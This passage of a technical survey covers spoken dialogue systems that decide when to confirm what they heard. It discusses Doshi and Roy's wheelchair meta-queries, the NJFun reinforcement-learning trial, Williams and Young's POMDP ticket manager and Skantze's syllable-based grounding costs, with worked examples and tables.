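Roy and colleagues set Flo's penalties by hand and found the policy extremely sensitive to its settings. They suggested that a system should adjust its rewards to its users' actual satisfaction. Doshi (2007) worked on this problem in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, a master's thesis that Roy supervised at MIT. Doshi's system was a dialogue manager for a robotic wheelchair that takes spoken directions.

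Doshi first had users score every action, which was tedious for them. Doshi and Roy add in *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement* that they often struggled to explain which scores would produce the behaviour a user wanted. The wheelchair also had to make a mistake before it could learn how much the user minded. Worse, it might never correct a wrong estimate. If it overestimated how much someone disliked open questions such as "Where do you want to go?", it would always confirm a guess instead, and so never find out that the estimate was wrong.

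Their alternative was the meta-query, a question about what the system should do. For example, the wheelchair might say, "I think you definitely want me to go to the printer", and then ask whether it should go. A user who hates wrong trips might agree, but refuse if the wheelchair had said that the printer was only a possibility. Either answer helps to show how bad this user considers a mistake compared with being asked a question, without the wheelchair having to make the mistake.

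The simplest version has four types of user, one for each combination of two penalties. A wrong movement loses 500 or 100 points, and a wrong confirmation loses 10 or 5. The other rewards are the same for everyone. The user's type is hidden, like the user's goal, and the system keeps a belief about both. It first solves an ordinary POMDP for each type, which shows, for example, whether that type of user would want a confirmation when the system is 90% sure of the destination. When the real user is asked the same question and answers, the system uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the types that would have given that answer.

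In simulations with a strict user, where a wrong movement lost 500 points, meta-queries changed the median reward little but prevented many of the large losses. They helped less with a tolerant user, mainly by letting the system skip unnecessary confirmations. Standard methods could solve the problem with four types, which was close to their limit, but not with 48.

Doshi and Roy (2008), in *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty*, therefore use a sample of about 15 possible models of the user. Each has its own penalties and its own probabilities for the words the user might say, and the system solves each one separately. It then calculates the Bayes risk of every action, which is the average number of points it expects to lose by taking that action instead of the best one under each model:

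BR(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · [ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(bᵢ, a′) − Qᵢ(bᵢ, a) ]

In this formula, wᵢ is the weight of model i, bᵢ is the belief about the user goal under that model, and Qᵢ is the value of taking an action and then following the model's best policy. Doshi and Roy write the risk with the opposite sign. If even the safest action has a risk above a set threshold, the system asks a meta-query. Afterwards it favours models whose policies would have chosen the action the user named.

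Suppose there are just two models, one of a tolerant user and one of a strict user, with these invented values.

| Action | Value if the user is tolerant | Value if the user is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the printer | 90 | 50 |
| Confirm first | 86 | 85 |

If the models are equally likely, driving has a risk of 17.5 points and confirming a risk of 2. Doshi's simulations used a threshold of 1 point, so the system would ask the user which to do. If the strict model had a weight of 0.8, the risk of confirming would fall to 0.8 and the system would confirm. Like a telephone system, this method uses a threshold, but it applies the threshold to the points at stake rather than to the recogniser's confidence. The method also looks only one step ahead in learning about the user, because it assumes that only its next action can improve its model.

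Four graduate students from the lab, including Doshi, tested the system for the thesis. They talked to a desktop computer because the wheelchair's computer took about seven seconds to choose each action. When the risk was too high, the system said it was confused, and the user clicked on the right action in a list. The system carried out a wrong action in two of 70 conversations. The 2008 paper also has four users and includes some of the same conversations, but it reports 57 interactions and no attempts to drive to a wrong place.

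In the 2008 test, the share of conversations with a meta-query fell from 79% in the first half of the interactions to 48% in the second. The system asked one on 22 of the 29 occasions when a user first requested a place, on 11 of 15 second requests and on 2 of 8 third requests. Doshi and Roy consider the trial too small for strong conclusions, and learning may not account for the whole fall. In the thesis, the penalty for a meta-query started at 1 point and grew by 1.5 each time the system asked one. If the 2008 test used the same rule, the system would have tended to ask fewer meta-queries over time even without learning.

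The system showed some learning within single conversations. One user asked for "the forecast", a word the system had not yet linked to any goal, and clicked on the option to show the weather. When he asked for the forecast again, the system asked, "Do you want the weather?"

Another user always instructed the system to act without confirming. By his tenth conversation it had replaced meta-queries with confirmations, and by the fourteenth it was acting at once. He then asked for Nick's office, the recogniser mostly returned "meeting", and the system announced that it was going to the meeting room. He was annoyed because he thought he had spoken clearly. When he gave his earlier instructions, he couldn't see how often the recogniser misheard him, so they were a poor guide to how he would weigh a confirmation against a wrong trip. To save computation, Doshi had also given wrong movements and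 wrong information the same penalty, so a user who was impatient to hear the time could make the wheelchair less cautious about where it drove.

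## NJFun: learning from phone calls when to confirm

Flo and the wheelchair chose their questions using penalties that researchers had set by hand or inferred from users' instructions. Researchers at AT&T Labs took another approach with NJFun, a telephone system that helped callers find things to do in New Jersey. They had NJFun choose at random whether to confirm what it had heard, recorded which calls succeeded, and computed a policy from the results. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in a journal in 2002) describes the experiment in full. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, credit this work with the first significant results showing that a learned policy can perform well with real users.

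NJFun asks the caller for a type of activity, a town and a time of day, in that order and at most twice each. It then searches its database using the items it obtained. The designers made the obvious choices in advance and left two kinds of choice open. One was how to ask. For example, NJFun could open with "How may I help you?" or request the name of an activity. The other was whether to confirm a value it had obtained, for example with "Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?", or to move on.

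NJFun cannot confirm a value implicitly by repeating it in the next question. If it mishears the town and doesn't ask the caller to confirm it, the caller can't discover the mistake until NJFun reads out the results.

### Seven features, 62 states

Singh and colleagues modelled the calls as an MDP. Its state has seven features.

| Feature | What it records |
|---|---|
| Greeting | Whether NJFun has greeted the caller |
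| Item | Whether NJFun is working on the activity, the town or the time, or has finished |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high, or the caller's "yes" or "no" to a confirmation |
| Value | Whether NJFun has a value for the current item |
| Tries | How many times NJFun has asked for the item (0, 1 or 2) |
| Grammar | Whether the recogniser was listening for this item only or for the others too |
| History | Whether NJFun had trouble with an earlier item |

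The three confidence levels divide the recogniser's scores into roughly equal groups, based on calls made during development. "High" means the top third of scores, so a score that barely reaches that third counts the same as a nearly perfect one. The history feature is also coarse. When NJFun is working on the town, for example, the feature records trouble if NJFun has no activity, has no confidence in the activity it heard, or had to ask for it twice.

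These features have 960 combinations, but only 62 can occur in a call. In 42 of the 62 states, NJFun has two options. Twelve of these choices are about how to ask. The other 30 are about whether to confirm, with six for the activity and twelve each for the town and the time. A policy picks one option in each of the 42 states, so there are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

Singh and colleagues kept the state small because every extra feature would have spread the same calls over more states. They left out, for instance, the recogniser's average score over the call and most of what had happened with earlier items. They also treated the state as known, although the caller's real wishes were hidden. They suggested that a POMDP might often suit such cases better.

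### From random choices to a policy

The training callers were 54 AT&T employees not involved in the project. Each had six tasks, such as finding a museum near Morristown for a rainy afternoon or a winery near Lambertville that opened in the morning. Whenever NJFun reached one of the 42 states, it picked one of the two options at random. The designers had worded the prompts so that any sequence of choices would make sense to a caller.

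This produced 311 complete calls. NJFun had opened 156 of them with the open question and 155 with the directive one. Singh and colleagues then estimated how callers responded to each action by counting:

P(s′ | s, a) = (times that action a in state s led to state s′) / (times that NJFun took action a in state s)

A call earned a reward of 1 if NJFun searched the database with exactly the activity, town and time in the task, and −1 otherwise. All other rewards were zero. The value of taking action a in state s is then

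Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the average immediate reward and γ is the discount factor, which Singh and colleagues set to 1. This is the same recursion as the earlier one for planning with beliefs, but with observed states instead of beliefs. Value iteration solves it by starting with rough values, recalculating each one from the values of the states that follow, and repeating until they barely change. The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

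A simplified example with invented numbers shows how values move backwards through a call. Suppose that in 40 training calls, NJFun has heard "morning" with medium confidence and has only this item left to settle. It confirms in 20 calls and completes 14, for an average reward of 0.4. In the other 20 it skips the confirmation and completes 10, for an average of 0. Confirming is better, so the state is worth 0.4. That 0.4 then counts towards the value of any earlier choice that leads to this state, such as whether to confirm the town.

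This method needs far fewer calls than testing whole policies one by one, because each call provides evidence about every choice NJFun made in it. But NJFun visited eight of its states, all near the end of a call, fewer than ten times each.

Tetreault, Bohus and Litman (2007), in *Estimating the Reliability of MDP Policies*, show how uncertain a policy's estimated value can be when it is based on small counts. If an action led to some state three times out of ten, its estimated probability is 0.3, the same as for 300 times out of 1,000, but the estimate from ten trials is much less reliable. Using a model built from 100 tutoring dialogues, they recalculated a policy's value under 1,000 sets of probabilities consistent with the counts. On a scale from −100 to 100, one policy had an estimated value of 32, with a 95% interval from −5 to 60. A policy whose model also included whether a concept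 was new or repeated had a narrower interval, from 28 to 59. NJFun's training set had three times as many dialogues, though they were much shorter.

### When the learned policy confirmed

NJFun learned to start with an open question and to become more directive if it had to ask again. When it asked again about the activity, it read out a list and asked the caller to choose. For the town, it usually asked a directive question but let the caller add the time.

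NJFun mostly confirmed values with lower confidence, but the cut-off depended on the item, which grammar the recogniser had used and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. It stopped confirming the activity only at high confidence, but sometimes stopped confirming the town and the time at lower levels. In *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*, Litman, Kearns and colleagues (2000) take the results to mean that the beginning of the call was the hardest part for NJFun.

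In one call under the learned policy, a caller answered the opening question with "I'd like to find um winetasting in Lambertville in the morning." NJFun recognised all three items with high confidence. It accepted the activity without confirmation, then confirmed the town and the time, although it had recorded no earlier trouble. A single confidence threshold could not produce this behaviour, because all three items had the same confidence level.

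It is unclear why the policy confirms a town but not an activity recognized with the same confidence. The same confidence level may correspond to different error rates for different items. The difference may also be due to chance, since the policy takes whichever option has the higher estimate, however small the gap. In several states the two estimates were identical, and NJFun kept choosing at random.

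### Results with new callers

Another 21 employees did the same six tasks with the learned policy, in 124 complete calls.

| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that completed the task | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Number of correct items, or −1 if any was wrong | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Recognition score (1 per correct item, 0.5 per missing one) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
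| Caller's rating of the call (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find the place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Task completion, the only measure the policy was meant to improve, rose by 12 percentage points, but the p-value was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Two related measures improved significantly. None of the callers' ratings changed significantly, although callers gave fewer very good and very bad ratings than before, and Singh and colleagues could not explain why.

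The improvement came entirely from the last four tasks, where completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two it fell from 66% to 55%, though the drop was not significant. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suits experienced callers, because most of the training calls came from people who had already used NJFun at least twice. But everyone was told to do the tasks in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of experience from that of the tasks themselves. When the system chose at random, callers did worse on the later tasks than on the first two, which suggests that the later ones were harder.

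The model had also predicted an average reward of 0.534 for the learned policy, which corresponds to completing 77% of calls, but the new callers' average was 0.274. Some shortfall is likely whenever a method picks the highest of many uncertain estimates, because it tends to pick those that are too high.

### Against hand-designed policies

Frampton and Lemon object that random choice is a weak baseline, and that a good hand-written policy would have been a better test. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They and other researchers could not agree on the best hand-written policy, and testing several on new callers would have been expensive, so they used the training calls instead. Because NJFun had chosen its actions at random, some calls happened to follow a given policy throughout, and the average reward in those calls estimates how well that policy would do.

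*Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) defines the five policies in this comparison. "Directive" here means NJFun always asks for one particular item.

| Policy | Matching calls | Average reward in those calls | Model's prediction | p-value against learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 12 | 0.67 | 0.534 | |
| Open questions, always confirm | 11 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
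| Open questions, never confirm | 15 | −0.20 | 0.064 | 0.01 |
| Directive questions, always confirm | 5 | −0.60 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Directive questions, never confirm | 11 | −0.08 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Mixture of open and directive | 13 | −0.08 | 0.063 | 0.06 |

This table favours the learned policy, which was derived from the same 311 calls and so reflects choices that happened to go well in them. In the 124 calls with new callers, which are a fairer test, its average reward was 0.274. NJFun averaged almost exactly the same in the 11 training calls in which it asked open questions and confirmed everything. With so few calls, the experiment does not show whether that simple policy is worse than the learned one or just as good.

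Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, criticises such comparisons more generally because researchers optimise the learned policy for a particular reward but compare it with hand-written rules that nobody has tuned for that reward. If the hand-written rule is a confidence threshold, Paek argues, researchers should use the threshold that gives the highest reward. Four of the five policies here either always confirm or never confirm, so those four are not tuned threshold rules.

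The model's predictions suggest that confirming was more useful after open questions. With open questions, always confirming raises the predicted reward from 0.064 to 0.32, equivalent to completing 66% of calls instead of 53%. With directive questions, always confirming makes almost no difference. Singh and colleagues checked the model on 1,000 randomly generated policies by comparing its predictions with the rewards in matching calls. The correlation was 0.31 overall and 0.5 for policies with more than ten matching calls. The predictions are therefore informative but rough, and the check reused the training calls.

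### A reward with no charge for questions

NJFun's reward included no penalty for asking questions, whereas Flo lost a point for every relevant question. If one NJFun policy asked three more questions per call than another over 1,000 calls and completed just one more call in total, it would still score higher. The method could therefore learn whether confirming helped to complete the task, but not whether that help was worth the caller's time.

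NJFun may have skipped some confirmations because a confirmation can itself go wrong. On the AT&T systems that Williams described, the recogniser was right about 92% of the time after a yes/no question. If NJFun had the right activity 95% of the time and its recogniser was as accurate on yes/no answers, a confirmation would catch a wrong activity in 4.6% of calls but reject a correct one in 7.6%. NJFun would then have to ask for the activity again and might mishear the answer. At high confidence, confirming can therefore reduce the chance of success. NJFun's reward didn't depend on how long the call took, so saving the caller time wasn't the reason it accepted "winetasting" without a question.

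A discount factor below 1 reduces later rewards, and Paek notes that this encourages shorter dialogues. Singh and colleagues did not use discounting in NJFun because they found that reasonable values made little difference to its policy. This may be partly because of how they modelled the calls. In the call about the winery, skipping the confirmation of the activity takes one step in the model, and so does confirming the town and getting a "yes". Discounting each step would reduce later rewards equally in both cases, even though the caller had to answer an extra question in the second.

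According to Paek, designers usually subtract a small amount for every turn and give a large reward or penalty at the end. For NJFun, a completed call is worth 2 points more than a failed one. If each question subtracted 0.05 points, a confirmation would have to raise the chance of completing the task by more than 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. The designer would then be accepting up to 40 extra questions for each additional completed call, a tradeoff they can discuss with the people who run the service. But Paek warns that policies are very sensitive to the reward and that designers almost always set it by intuition.

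Learning from calls still gives a designer no help in choosing the reward. Litman, Singh and colleagues (2000), in *NJFun*, list this among the main limitations of their method. They hoped to explore rewards given during the call, which could include a penalty for each question, and rewards learned from data.

The NJFun experiment can't show how large the penalty for asking questions should have been. The comparison between the random and learned policies covers eight measures, but call length is not one of them. Callers' ratings stayed about the same, but that could also happen if people liked completing more calls and disliked the extra questions. Singh and colleagues also note that some people enjoy frequent confirmations, even unnecessary ones, because these reassure them that the system understands.

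Frampton and Lemon describe another experiment by Marilyn Walker, one of NJFun's designers, in which callers supplied the reward. The system, ELVIS, let people read email over the telephone, and its reward was a satisfaction score based mostly on a survey after each task. It learned who should lead the conversation and how to summarise and read messages, but not when to confirm. After training on 219 dialogues with 73 people, it received significantly higher satisfaction scores from six new users. Walker also found that task completion, recognition scores, interruptions by the caller and rejected answers predicted satisfaction, together explaining 39% of the variation. Elapsed time and the number of turns were not significant predictors, so a large penalty per turn would have been hard to justify from callers' reports, at least for ELVIS.

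## Buying a ticket: planned questions against fixed rules

Williams and Young's 2007 paper, the source of the voicemail example, uses a reward that penalizes both time and errors, unlike NJFun's reward. The paper compares several dialogue managers on the same task, selling simulated callers a ticket between two of three cities. Williams, Poupart and Young had already made several of these comparisons on this task in *Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Dialogue Management*.

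The manager has 16 actions. It can greet the caller and ask how it can help, ask for the origin or the destination, confirm any of the three cities as either one, submit any of the six possible trips, or give up. The hidden state combines the trip the caller wants (6 possibilities), what the caller has just said (18) and the history of the call (18). The history records whether this is the first turn and how often the caller has mentioned the origin and the destination, each counted separately as never, once or more than once. That makes 6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 states, plus one for the end of the call.

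The problem is too large to solve exactly, so Williams and colleagues used an approximate method called Perseus. It collects 500 beliefs that arise in random calls and repeatedly improves the policy at those beliefs only. For each belief it stores a whole plan, and it can also calculate that plan's value at beliefs in between. The simpler method of copying the action from the nearest solved belief can't do this.

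### What a turn costs

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Submitting the right trip | 10 |
| Submitting the wrong trip | −10 |
| Giving up | −5 |
| Confirming a city the caller hasn't mentioned | −3 |
| Any other turn | −1 |

There is also a penalty of 100 points for greeting the caller after the first turn, which simply forbids it.

These numbers determine how many turns are worth spending to avoid an error. A right ticket after 15 turns of questions scores 10 − 15 = −5 points, the same as giving up at once. The right ticket is worth 20 points more than the wrong one, so to be worth asking, a question that takes one turn has to raise the chance of the right ticket by more than 5 percentage points. If the manager can't ask anything more, it should submit its best guess when that guess has a probability above 0.25, and otherwise give up. At the start of a call, with six equally likely trips,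 a guess would lose 6.7 points on average, so even giving up is better.

Williams and colleagues also discounted rewards by 5% per turn, which makes long calls slightly worse. With the discount, the point at which a late success is worth no more than giving up immediately falls from 15 questions to between 13 and 14.

### Two weak answers

The POMDP manager's main advantage in this task is that it can add up weak evidence, as with the two recognitions of "Boston" earlier. In the 2007 paper's example, a caller orders a pizza, and the recogniser twice returns "small" with low confidence. A threshold rule discards both answers.

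Suppose there are three sizes, a result with this score is right 70% of the time, and the rule requires 80%. If the recogniser's errors are independent, the belief in "small" rises from 0.33 to 0.70 after the first answer and to 0.92 after the second. The table shows the value of then asking "Did you say small?", assuming the same rewards as for the tickets and a recogniser that gets one in ten yes/no answers wrong.

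| Answers so far | Belief in "small" | Value of ordering now | Value of information from confirming |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small" | 0.70 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| "small", "small" | 0.92 | 8.3 | 0 |

After one answer, the confirmation is worth slightly more than the 1 point deducted for asking it. After a second weak answer, it is worth nothing under one-step lookahead, because "small" would still be the most likely size even if the recogniser returned "no".

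A belief also helps when recognition results conflict. Williams, Poupart and Young, in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management*, describe a caller who orders a small pizza, which the recogniser gets right with a score of 0.83. When the system asks about the crust, the caller says "just normal" and the recogniser returns "large normal" with a score of 0.35. A system that stores one value for the size has to keep "small" or replace it with "large". A system with a belief can move a modest amount of probability from "small" to "large", because the second score is low.

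### Against an MDP

The first competing system is an MDP manager with 11 states. Nine of them record whether the value for each of the two cities is missing, heard but not confirmed, or confirmed. The other two mark the start and end of the call. The manager learned its policy by trial and error on simulated calls. When a new answer contradicts an old one, it stores the new one.

Williams and colleagues varied the recogniser's error rate from 0 to 0.65. The POMDP manager scored higher than the MDP manager throughout, and its lead grew with the error rate. At an error rate of 0.5, the POMDP manager averaged 0.7 points per call and the MDP manager averaged −3.1. The difference of 3.8 points is equivalent to almost four questions per call.

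An example shows where the lead comes from. Suppose the manager asks for the origin three times at an error rate of 0.3, the caller answers with just the city name each time, and the recogniser returns A, A and then C. In the simulation, a mishearing is equally likely to produce any of the 17 other things a caller can say, so each particular wrong result has a probability of about 0.018. The three results are therefore about 40 times as likely if the caller said A as if the caller said C, but the MDP manager has C on record.

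These figures leave out confidence scores. To include them, Williams and colleagues gave the MDP manager two confidence levels for each value, which raised the number of states to 51. A third level raised it to 171 but did not improve performance. The POMDP manager used the exact confidence score to decide how far to shift its belief. It still performed better than the MDP manager, although moderately informative confidence scores helped the MDP manager more.

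At an error rate of 0.5, very informative scores raised the POMDP manager's average from 0.7 to 3.2. The best threshold on these scores misjudged only 8% of results, compared with 50% if the scores carried no information. Also using the scores to plan the manager's policy made little difference. Williams and colleagues suggest this may be because the calls lasted only a few turns.

### Three hand-written rules

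Williams describes the three hand-written policies in the comparison as common in commercial systems. All three open with the greeting and then ask for whichever city is missing.

| Policy | Confirms? | If an answer makes no sense | Largest lead of the POMDP manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Never | Asks again | About 1.2 points |
| Give up | Never | Ends the call | About 2.5 points |
| Confirm | Every city | Asks again | About 5 points |

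The last column gives upper limits read from the scales of the published graphs, so the true maximum may be somewhat smaller.

The POMDP manager did at least as well as all three at every error rate. With perfect recognition, the two policies that never confirmed matched it because there was no conflicting evidence to resolve. The policy that confirmed every city did worst at every error rate, even the highest.

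If recognition is perfect and the caller gives one city in reply to the greeting and the other when asked, the retry policy submits the trip after two turns and the confirm policy after four. The two confirmations lose 2 points, or about 2.6 with discounting, and can't improve the result. When the recogniser makes errors, the confirmations catch some of them, but Williams and colleagues found that the harm from longer calls still outweighed the benefit of extra certainty.

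Always confirming after open questions did better in NJFun's training calls than any other hand-designed policy, which seems to show the opposite. But NJFun had no penalty for confirming, so a confirmation only had to improve the caller's chance of success. In the ticket task, two confirmations have to improve that chance by more than 10 percentage points. If a wrong ticket lost 90 points instead of 10, they would only have to improve it by more than 2 percentage points, and the order of the three policies could well change.

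The simulated recogniser also puts confirmation at a disadvantage because it misrecognises every kind of utterance equally often, whereas on AT&T's real systems yes/no answers were considerably easier to recognise than city names. Without that advantage, there is little reason to confirm a city instead of asking for it again, because a correctly recognised "no" rules out only one city, while a repeated answer gives the right one. The result is good evidence against confirming everything regardless of the stakes, but it doesn't show that confirmations are generally a poor use of a turn.

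The retry policy fits on one small flowchart. If the POMDP manager scored 0.7 at an error rate of 0.5 and led the retry policy by at most 1.2 points, the retry policy scored at least −0.5, much better than the MDP manager's −3.1. One likely reason is that the retry policy asks again when an answer contradicts the value it already has, while the MDP manager overwrites that value. So the large gap between the POMDP and MDP managers is partly due to the MDP manager being weak. Compared with the best of the three simple rules, planning and belief tracking together gained about as much as saving one question per call.

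None of the three rules used confidence scores, so the comparison doesn't include the threshold rule that designers mostly relied on. Paek's objection to the NJFun comparison applies here too, since nobody had tuned these rules to the reward.

Williams and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They calculated how many points each step of a hand-written policy would earn for each possible hidden state. During a call, the system kept a belief and jumped to the step with the highest expected value, even if the flowchart had no arrow leading there. The confirm policy, for example, could skip a confirmation and submit the trip once the belief was strong enough. This improved all three policies at almost every error rate and often brought them close to the POMDP manager. When confidence scores were very informative, the improved policies performed about as well as the manager. A designer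 who already has a working flowchart may therefore get most of the POMDP manager's benefit by adding a belief.

### Without planning

Another manager in the 2007 paper keeps a belief like the POMDP manager's but always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It asked too few questions and scored far below the POMDP manager.

This happens because a question earns −1, while submitting a trip that has probability p of being right earns 20p − 10 on average. The manager therefore submits whenever p is above 0.45, even when the trip is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that recognition is perfect and the caller begins with "I'd like to go to B". The origin must be A or C, each with a probability of 0.5. Submitting either trip earns 0 points on average, which beats −1, so the manager sells a ticket without asking where the caller is leaving from. Asking first would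 have earned 10 − 1 = 9 points.

This manager compares only the immediate points for each action and ignores what the caller might answer. It asks at the start of the call only because a question loses fewer points than a wild guess. One-step lookahead is considerably stronger. In the same situation, it would ask, because submitting scores 0 points while asking and then submitting scores 9. The poor result is therefore not evidence against one-step lookahead, which Williams and Young did not test in this comparison. It also isn't quite a fair test of systems such as RavenClaw, because their scores included a stand-in for the later benefit of confirming and the ticket task has no such stand-in.

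*Using Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations* (Williams, Poupart and Young, 2005) tested a different shortcut, Q-MDP, which looks beyond the current turn. It assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is. When the caller has named only the destination, any question is therefore valued at −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 points, because the whole trip is assumed to be known one turn later. This is enough to stop the manager from submitting too early, but asking for the origin gets the same value as asking for the destination again. Q-MDP did worse than the POMDP and MDP managers. A general preference for asking before acting is not enough, because a manager also has to estimate what each answer would reveal.

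### Simulated callers and a chosen reward

All these scores come from simulations that favoured the POMDP manager, because it planned with the same probabilities that generated the callers' replies and the recogniser's errors. Real error rates vary from caller to caller, so Williams and colleagues tested policies planned for error rates of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55 at other rates. The scores changed gradually.

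That test varied the recogniser's error rate but not the kind of errors it made. In the simulation, errors are independent and spread evenly over 17 alternatives. At an error rate of 0.3, the recogniser returns the same wrong result twice in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so two matching answers are almost always right. If a real recogniser repeated half its mistakes when the caller repeated the answer, the figure would be 15%. A POMDP manager that still assumed independent errors would then trust repeated answers far too much, as RavenClaw's simple update did.

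The simulated callers are also unusually patient. Their replies depend only on the trip they want and the manager's last action, so they answer a repeated question as helpfully the fifth time as the first. In the 2005 experiments, Williams and colleagues set the probabilities of these replies by hand, based on their experience testing such systems.

For the 2007 paper, Williams and Young tested how much the policy depended on its model of the caller. They split a corpus of 144 real dialogues in half and estimated a user model from each half. A policy planned with one model scored nearly as well with the other. This is some evidence that the policy doesn't rely on the habits of one group of speakers, but both halves came from the same experiment, and the people in it were not talking to the ticket system.

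*Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel* describes how Williams and Young collected the corpus. Volunteers asked for help with tasks such as finding a hotel in a fictitious town. They believed a speech recogniser was processing what they said, but a typist transcribed it and a program added errors. Another volunteer, the "wizard", read the garbled text and replied by voice. The error rate had four levels, from none to about 63% of words per turn.

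When the wizards knew that something had gone wrong, they could ask the user to repeat or confirm, or they could move on to another question about the task. At the medium error level, with about 46% of words wrong, asking another task question more often led to a full understanding of the user's next reply. At the highest error level, it led to more misunderstandings that the wizard failed to notice. After such a misunderstanding, users openly signalled a problem in at most about 20% of turns.

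The ticket results also depend on the reward, which Williams and colleagues chose. An early version had no penalty for confirming a city that the caller hadn't mentioned, so the POMDP manager confirmed cities before asking for any, with questions like "Are you leaving from A?" This was the best policy under that reward because, with only three cities, the manager could find the right one by elimination. Williams and colleagues thought this inappropriate and added the 3-point penalty.

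As a side effect of the new penalty, the manager can repeat a question instead of confirming the answer, as two sample calls from Williams and colleagues show. In both, the caller says "I'd like to go to B", the recogniser returns "from B", and the manager goes on to ask for the destination and the origin. With a policy planned for an error rate of 0.1, the manager then prints the ticket. With one planned for 0.3, it first asks, "Where are you leaving from again?" A person would probably have said, "From A, is that right?" But the manager can't be certain that the caller has mentioned an origin at all, so confirming risks losing 3 points, while asking again loses only 1.

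The dialogues with wizards provide a partial check on the penalty per turn. Williams and Young looked for the measures that best predicted user satisfaction. At the highest error level, the main predictor was whether the user had completed the task. At the lowest nonzero error level, the number of turns also mattered, and with one measure of task completion it was the only significant predictor. A fixed penalty of 1 point per turn may therefore be too high for callers whose speech the recogniser often gets wrong and too low for those whose speech it usually gets right.

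## Implicit confirmation and the cost of each choice

The ticket manager could not confirm a city implicitly, by repeating it in the next question, and its designers set the penalties by hand. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) included implicit confirmation and estimated the cost of every reply from recorded dialogues. "Grounding" is a linguist's term for how people in a conversation show each other what they have understood.

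The dialogues came from Higgins, a system at the Swedish university KTH that gives walking directions. Higgins has no access to the user's position, so it asks what the user can see and rules out the places that don't fit. Sixteen people tried it in a virtual city and spoke 2,007 utterances. When a user says "I can see a red building", Higgins can reply in four ways:

- accept: "Ok, can you see a tree in front of you?"
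- confirm implicitly: "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?"
- confirm explicitly: "A red building?"
- reject: "What did you say?"

### Costs in syllables

Skantze measured both the effort of a confirmation and the damage from a mistake in one unit, the number of syllables that the user and the system speak. He chose this over user satisfaction, the more natural measure, because people can only rate a whole dialogue, not a single reply. The syllable count predicted satisfaction better than any other measure in his data and explained 62% of its variation.

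The costs depend on three quantities, all measured in syllables. M is the number that a misunderstanding adds to the dialogue. R is the number it takes to get equally useful information after rejecting something correct. g is the length of the confirmation itself, such as one syllable for "Red?".

| Reply | Cost if the word is correct | Cost if the word is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | M |
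| Implicit confirmation | g + 0.1 | g + 1.2 + 0.82 M |
| Explicit confirmation | g + 1.4 + 0.33 R | g + 2.1 |
| Reject | R | 0 |

As RavenClaw does with its scores, the system weights the two costs by p, the probability that the word is correct, and picks the reply with the lowest expected cost.

The small constants are the average lengths of users' answers. The larger ones, 0.82 and 0.33, are failure rates. When Higgins confirmed a word implicitly, it treated the word as correct unless the user objected, and users failed to object to 82% of the wrong words. When it asked for explicit confirmation, it treated the word as wrong unless the user confirmed it, and users failed to confirm 33% of the correct words. Skantze suggests that people often didn't recognise the purpose of a fragment such as "Red?", partly because Higgins had no elaborate model of intonation.

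### A mailbox and a two-storey building

M and R differ from word to word because some words help Higgins narrow down the user's position much more than others. A mailbox would rule out 78.2% of the user's possible positions, while the word "two" in "a two storey building" would rule out only 11.8%. The average accepted word ruled out 33.6% and took 15 syllables of conversation to obtain.

To find R, Skantze works out how many average words would narrow down the position as much as "mailbox" does:

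(1 − 0.336)ⁿ = 1 − 0.782

This gives n = 3.72, so R is 3.72 × 15, or about 56 syllables. For "two", n is 0.31 and R is 4.6 syllables.

A wrong word may lead Higgins to rule out the user's real position and restart the search, which takes 97 syllables on average. This doesn't always happen, since a user who didn't say "mailbox" may still be near one. Skantze estimates the probability of losing the real position as the share of positions that the word rules out. M is therefore about 76 syllables for "mailbox" (97 × 0.782) and 11.4 for "two".

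With p at 0.7, the expected costs in syllables are as follows.

| Reply | "Mailbox" | "Two" |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 22.8 | 3.4 |
| Implicit confirmation | 21.1 | 4.2 |
| Explicit confirmation | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Reject | 39.1 | 3.2 |

Higgins should therefore ask "A mailbox?" but discard "two", although its confidence in both is equal. Confirming either one takes a few syllables, which is little compared with the 56 or 76 at stake for the mailbox, but about as much as Higgins would lose by discarding "two".

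Skantze also considers the start of the dialogue, when the user says "I want to go to an ATM". If Higgins gets this wrong, an average of 262 syllables pass before the user arrives at the wrong place or states the goal again. He plots the costs for all three examples, and his formulas give these thresholds.

| Word | Reject | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
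| "Mailbox" | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| "Two" | Below 0.71 | Never | Never | Above 0.71 |
| "ATM" | Below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.96 | Never | Above 0.96 |

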